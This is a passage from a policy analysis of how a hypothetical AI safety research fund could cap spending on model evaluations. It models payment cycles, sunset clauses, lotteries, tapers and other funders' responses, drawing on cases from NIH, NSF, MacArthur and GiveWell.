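Assume the fund now caps evaluations at 35%. If the cap covers only new awards, evaluations may receive 0.35 × $13.3 million = $4.7 million in new awards a year, down from $8 million. Older grants run to their agreed end dates, so evaluations' share of spending falls gradually.

If the cap covers all spending, the limit is 0.35 × $40 million = $14 million. But the fund has already promised $16 million to evaluations, so it can't make any new awards on the topic in the first year. The table shows yearly payments under each version.

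| Year | New awards, if the cap covers new awards | Evaluations' share | Already promised, if the cap covers all spending | New awards | Evaluations' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $8M | 60% | $16M | $8M | 60% |
| 1 | $4.7M | 52% | $16M | None | 40% |
| 2 | $4.7M | 43% | $8M | $6M | 35% |
| 3 | $4.7M | 35% | $6M | $8M | 35% |
| 4 | $4.7M | 35% | $14M | None | 35% |
| 5 | $4.7M | 35% | $8M | $6M | 35% |
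| 6 | $4.7M | 35% | $6M | $8M | 35% |

The cap on all spending works faster, but it creates a cycle. The fund makes no evaluations awards in year 1, so no evaluations grants end just before year 4, and the cap again leaves no room for new ones. A newcomer who is ready in year 4 has to wait a year, and this repeats every third year after that.

The first closed year is the hardest on evaluations groups. Every group whose grant ends just before that year loses its funding, however good its work. Groups that started a year later can compete for $6 million.

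The other four topics get the opposite cycle. Their new awards rise from $5.3 million to $13.3 million in year 1, then fall to $7.3 million and back to $5.3 million. Grantmakers would have to find two and a half times as much good work in one year and reject similar work two years later.

### Removing the cycle

The fund can avoid the cycle by limiting each year's new awards to an equal part of the total it wants:

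yearly limit = cap × budget ÷ length of grants = 0.35 × $40 million ÷ 3 = $4.7 million.

With a steady budget, this is the same as capping new awards at 35%. The fund has to accept that evaluations will stay above 35% for two years.

A fund that must get under $14 million quickly can still stop the cycle from repeating by varying the length of its grants. In year 2, $4.7 million of its $6 million in evaluations awards would run for two years instead of three. In year 3, the same would apply to $3.3 million of its $8 million. From year 4, grants worth $4.7 million a year would end each year, making room for the same amount in new grants. This doesn't help the groups that lose their funding in year 1, and it gives some later grantees less security.

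Growth also makes the cycle less severe. If the budget doubled to $80 million in year 1, the limit would be $28 million, and new evaluations awards would cycle through $12 million, $8 million and $8 million. Coefficient Giving expected its giving to more than double in 2026, so a cap on its total spending might not have closed any topic to applicants that year, though it could do so when growth stopped.

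The fund could instead reduce grants that are already running. The US National Science Foundation's continuing grants allow this. According to NSF's *Standard and Continuing Grants*, a continuing grant promises support for an initial period, usually a year, and later payments depend on available funds and satisfactory results. The hypothetical fund would need to cut only $2 million from running grants to meet its limit in year 1. But it would break promises to groups that had done nothing wrong, and it would still have no money for new evaluations awards.

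Paying for each grant in full at the start would remove the overlap between years, but it would cut the number of new grants in year 1 to a third. When the NIH expanded upfront payment, its cancer institute estimated that it would fund 4% of applications for two common grant types, down from 9%, according to AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding*. Congress then barred the NIH from spending more on upfront payment in 2026 than it had in 2025, but the 2027 budget request proposes paying for all new research project grants upfront.

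### When an expiry date meets a new priority list

Suppose the fund caps new awards and adds a rotating priority list. The two rules complement each other, because the cap frees $3.3 million a year in new awards for other topics and the list shows researchers where that money will go. The fund should publish the list about a year before the cap starts, since newcomers may need that long to prepare.

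Sunset clauses are harder to combine with the list. Suppose the fund relaunches agent foundations with a single call and makes three-year grants worth $6 million a year. It keeps the topic on the list for three years and sets the sunset date for the end of the third. Each of these terms is reasonable on its own, but if nobody renews the topic, all of its grants end on the day the fund stops accepting renewals and new proposals, and spending falls from $6 million a year to nothing.

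If a third of the grants had started each year, spending would fall to $4 million, then $2 million, then zero. Some specialists would still have work while others looked for jobs, and the fund would have two years to reverse its decision before the last group closed.

The fund should also set the sunset date at least a year after the topic leaves the list. Reviewers could then see who still applies when the topic no longer has an advantage. If good applications keep coming, people probably care about the topic itself, whereas a sudden drop in applications suggests that many had chosen the topic because it was listed. This evidence is useful only if the fund still accepts applications on unlisted topics.

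### Draws with too few proposals

Next, the fund holds a separate lottery within each topic's allocation. After the cap, each of the four smaller topics has about $2.2 million a year for new awards. At an assumed $400,000 a year per grant, that pays for five grants in each. The fund can make 11 grants in evaluations.

If the fund wants at least two qualified proposals for every award, each smaller topic needs ten. Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round endorsed about 16% of applications, so at that rate ten qualified proposals would take about 64 applications. The whole fund would need roughly 400 a year. The UK AI Security Institute received twice as many in one round, but those applications covered the whole field. A topic with a few dozen specialists might never produce 64. The 16% rate is a rough guide, because Manifund reports that grants in that round averaged only about $30,000, and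 reviewers may be stricter about larger ones.

If only six proposals qualify for five awards, a draw would only reject one good project. Funding all six would probably be a better use of everyone's time, and would cost another $400,000 a year, or 1% of the budget. If only three qualify, the fund should save the rest of the money for that topic's next round. The fund could instead combine the four smaller topics in one draw for 20 awards, but it would no longer control how many awards each topic received.

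With separate draws, a fund can also reject a strong evaluations proposal while funding a weaker one on another topic. Goldberg and colleagues treat this as a fault within a single competition, and their MERIT method rules it out. A fund that divides its money by topic has to accept such outcomes between topics, because it has decided that reviewers' scores shouldn't determine the whole portfolio.

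A lottery would make it more obvious that a cap on all spending creates a cycle. If 30 evaluations proposals qualified each year, each would have no chance of funding in year 1, a 50% chance in year 2 and a 67% chance in year 3. Applicants who understood the cycle would hold their best ideas for year 3, which would make that year's odds worse than the fund had planned. With equal yearly awards, each proposal's chance would stay at about 37%.

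### Who pays for a taper

Suppose the fund ends its agent foundations program but gives the groups in it half their funding for one more year, which costs $3 million. The fund has already announced that another topic will get the program's full $6 million from the day it ends. The new topic therefore starts with only $3 million, and half of the awards people were preparing for have to wait.

To avoid this, the fund could set aside $1 million a year, or 2.5% of its budget, during the old topic's three-year term. If reviewers renewed the topic, the fund could release the money for other grants.

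Tapers also slow the effect of a cap. When new awards for evaluations fall from $8 million to $4.7 million, groups whose work costs $3.3 million a year lose their funding in each of the first three years. Giving those groups a year at half funding would cost $1.7 million a year. Evaluations' share would then fall to about 56%, 48% and 39% in those years, and would reach 35% only in the fourth. The fund should decide in advance whether tapers count towards the cap. If they do, less money will be left under the cap for the groups that won new awards.

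The MacArthur Foundation used a long taper when it left nuclear security. Its grants had averaged about $15 million a year, roughly a third of all private funding for nuclear issues (Toma, 2022, *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*). It then spent about $30 million over its final three years in the field. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of ten core organisations found some replacement money during that time, but most of the ten still worried about whether they could continue as before. MacArthur had ended the programme earlier than it first planned, and its staff concluded that a funder should have a concrete exit plan from the start.

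### If other funders follow or offset the cap

Once the cap on new awards has taken full effect, the fund spends $10 million a year less on evaluations. How much this changes the field depends on what other funders spend. If they have $20 million a year for the same five topics and spend $8 million of it on evaluations, then evaluations received 53% of all funding for those topics before the cap.

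| Other funders' response | Their spending on evaluations | Evaluations' share of all funding |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to their plans | $8M | 37% |
| Replace half of the cut | $13M | 45% |
| Replace the whole cut | $18M | 53% |
| Cut by the same proportion | $4.7M | 31% |

To replace the whole cut, the other funders would have to put 90% of their money into one topic, which is unlikely. Following the fund is easier and could push evaluations below the share the fund intended. A dominant funder that expects others to follow should therefore set its cap above the share it wants for the whole field.

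There is some evidence from American universities that different funders' spending moves together. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, studied 3,460 science departments and similar units from 2010 to 2014. A 1% increase in federal funding was associated with a 0.41% increase in nonprofit funding and a 0.47% increase in industry funding. If the same relationship held for cuts, the other funders in the example would cut their spending on evaluations from $8 million to about $6.4 million.

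That condition is very uncertain. Lanahan and colleagues don't claim that federal money caused the increases. A department that hires a star researcher, for example, may attract every kind of funder at once. The researchers' model also failed one of the standard statistical checks, and they measured money for whole fields, not for topics within them.

New funders may enter a field for their own reasons. Toma expected Longview Philanthropy to add about $10 million a year to nuclear security funding, which would have reduced the gap left by MacArthur to about $5 million. But some of MacArthur's grantees had few other large funders, and new money for the field would not necessarily reach them.

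Funders who want to rescue the same group may each wait for the other to pay. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes this problem. GiveWell asked its largest donor, Good Ventures, to announce its grants before other donors decided on theirs. Another donor wanted a charity to receive more than GiveWell thought best. The charity would have raised $6.3 million or $7.3 million, depending on who knew the other's plans first, so GiveWell split the difference and set the target at $6.8 million.

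A cap that counts every funder's spending makes this problem worse. It measures crowding better, but if another donor gives $1 million to evaluations, the fund has to spend $1 million less on them, which gives that donor a good reason to hide its plans. The fund could reduce the problem by counting other funders' money once a year and keeping its own allocation fixed until the next count.

Even then, an offset can build up over several years. Suppose another donor gives $1 million towards a group's shortfall. The fund fills half of any remaining shortfall each year, and the rest carries over. Because of the gift, the fund gives $500,000 less in the first year, $250,000 less in the second and $125,000 less in the third. By then the gift has raised the group's total income by only $125,000.

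Funders had little theory to guide them when GiveWell was considering these choices. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), an economist said that nobody had studied this kind of coordination. Joint calls may be the simplest answer, because the funders can agree on an amount before anyone applies. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org together offered up to $10 million for research on safety in multi-agent AI systems.

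### What the fund should record

A fund can't judge a cap from its grants alone, so before applying the cap each year, grantmakers should write down which proposals they would fund without it. They can later compare the projects that the cap excluded with those that took their place.

The fund should keep scores for rejected proposals and find out what the applicants did next. Wang explains that studies of funded grants alone can't properly test a selection rule, because they leave out the proposals that the rule rejected. One study of whether disagreement among reviewers predicts success covered only the 227 funded proposals out of 2,063 applications. Tracing rejected work takes effort, and Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected conference papers in the main study.

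A few deliberate exceptions would provide better evidence. Wang describes how extra government money let one NIH institute fund 165 grants that had scored below its usual funding line. After adjustment for differences between fields, they received about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants above the line. The hypothetical fund could support two evaluations proposals a year drawn from those the cap had excluded. At $400,000 a year each, these exceptions would eventually cost $2.4 million a year, or 6% of the budget, because six would be running at once. Ten such grants over five years would be far too few to prove anything, but they might reveal a serious mistake.

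The National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) notes that ordinary draws can provide similar comparisons. But with 11 awards a year for 30 qualified evaluations proposals, the fund would have only 33 winners and 57 losers after three years, if nobody applied twice. That is about as many people as in New Zealand's inconclusive study, so a three-year sunset review would have to rely mostly on other evidence.

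*The experimental research funder's handbook* suggests another use of a draw. Two panels judge the same proposals in different ways. The funder supports the proposals both approve, rejects those both turn down, and draws lots when the panels disagree. The fund could use its own grantmakers as one panel and outsiders as the other, to learn whether the grantmakers' preference for familiar work leads them to miss good projects.

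The fund also needs a dated copy of its grant records from each year, showing every grant's topic, total value and yearly payments, because public databases can change later. Manifund found that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. A change of that size could make a fund appear to have met a cap it had broken.

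Finally, the fund should choose its main measure of success before the rules take effect, as Stafford (2025) recommends for any funding experiment. For rules meant to reduce crowding, it could count how many grantees are still working on the less crowded topics a year after their grants end. The share of money going to each topic would be a poor measure, because a cap changes that share even if nobody does better research.
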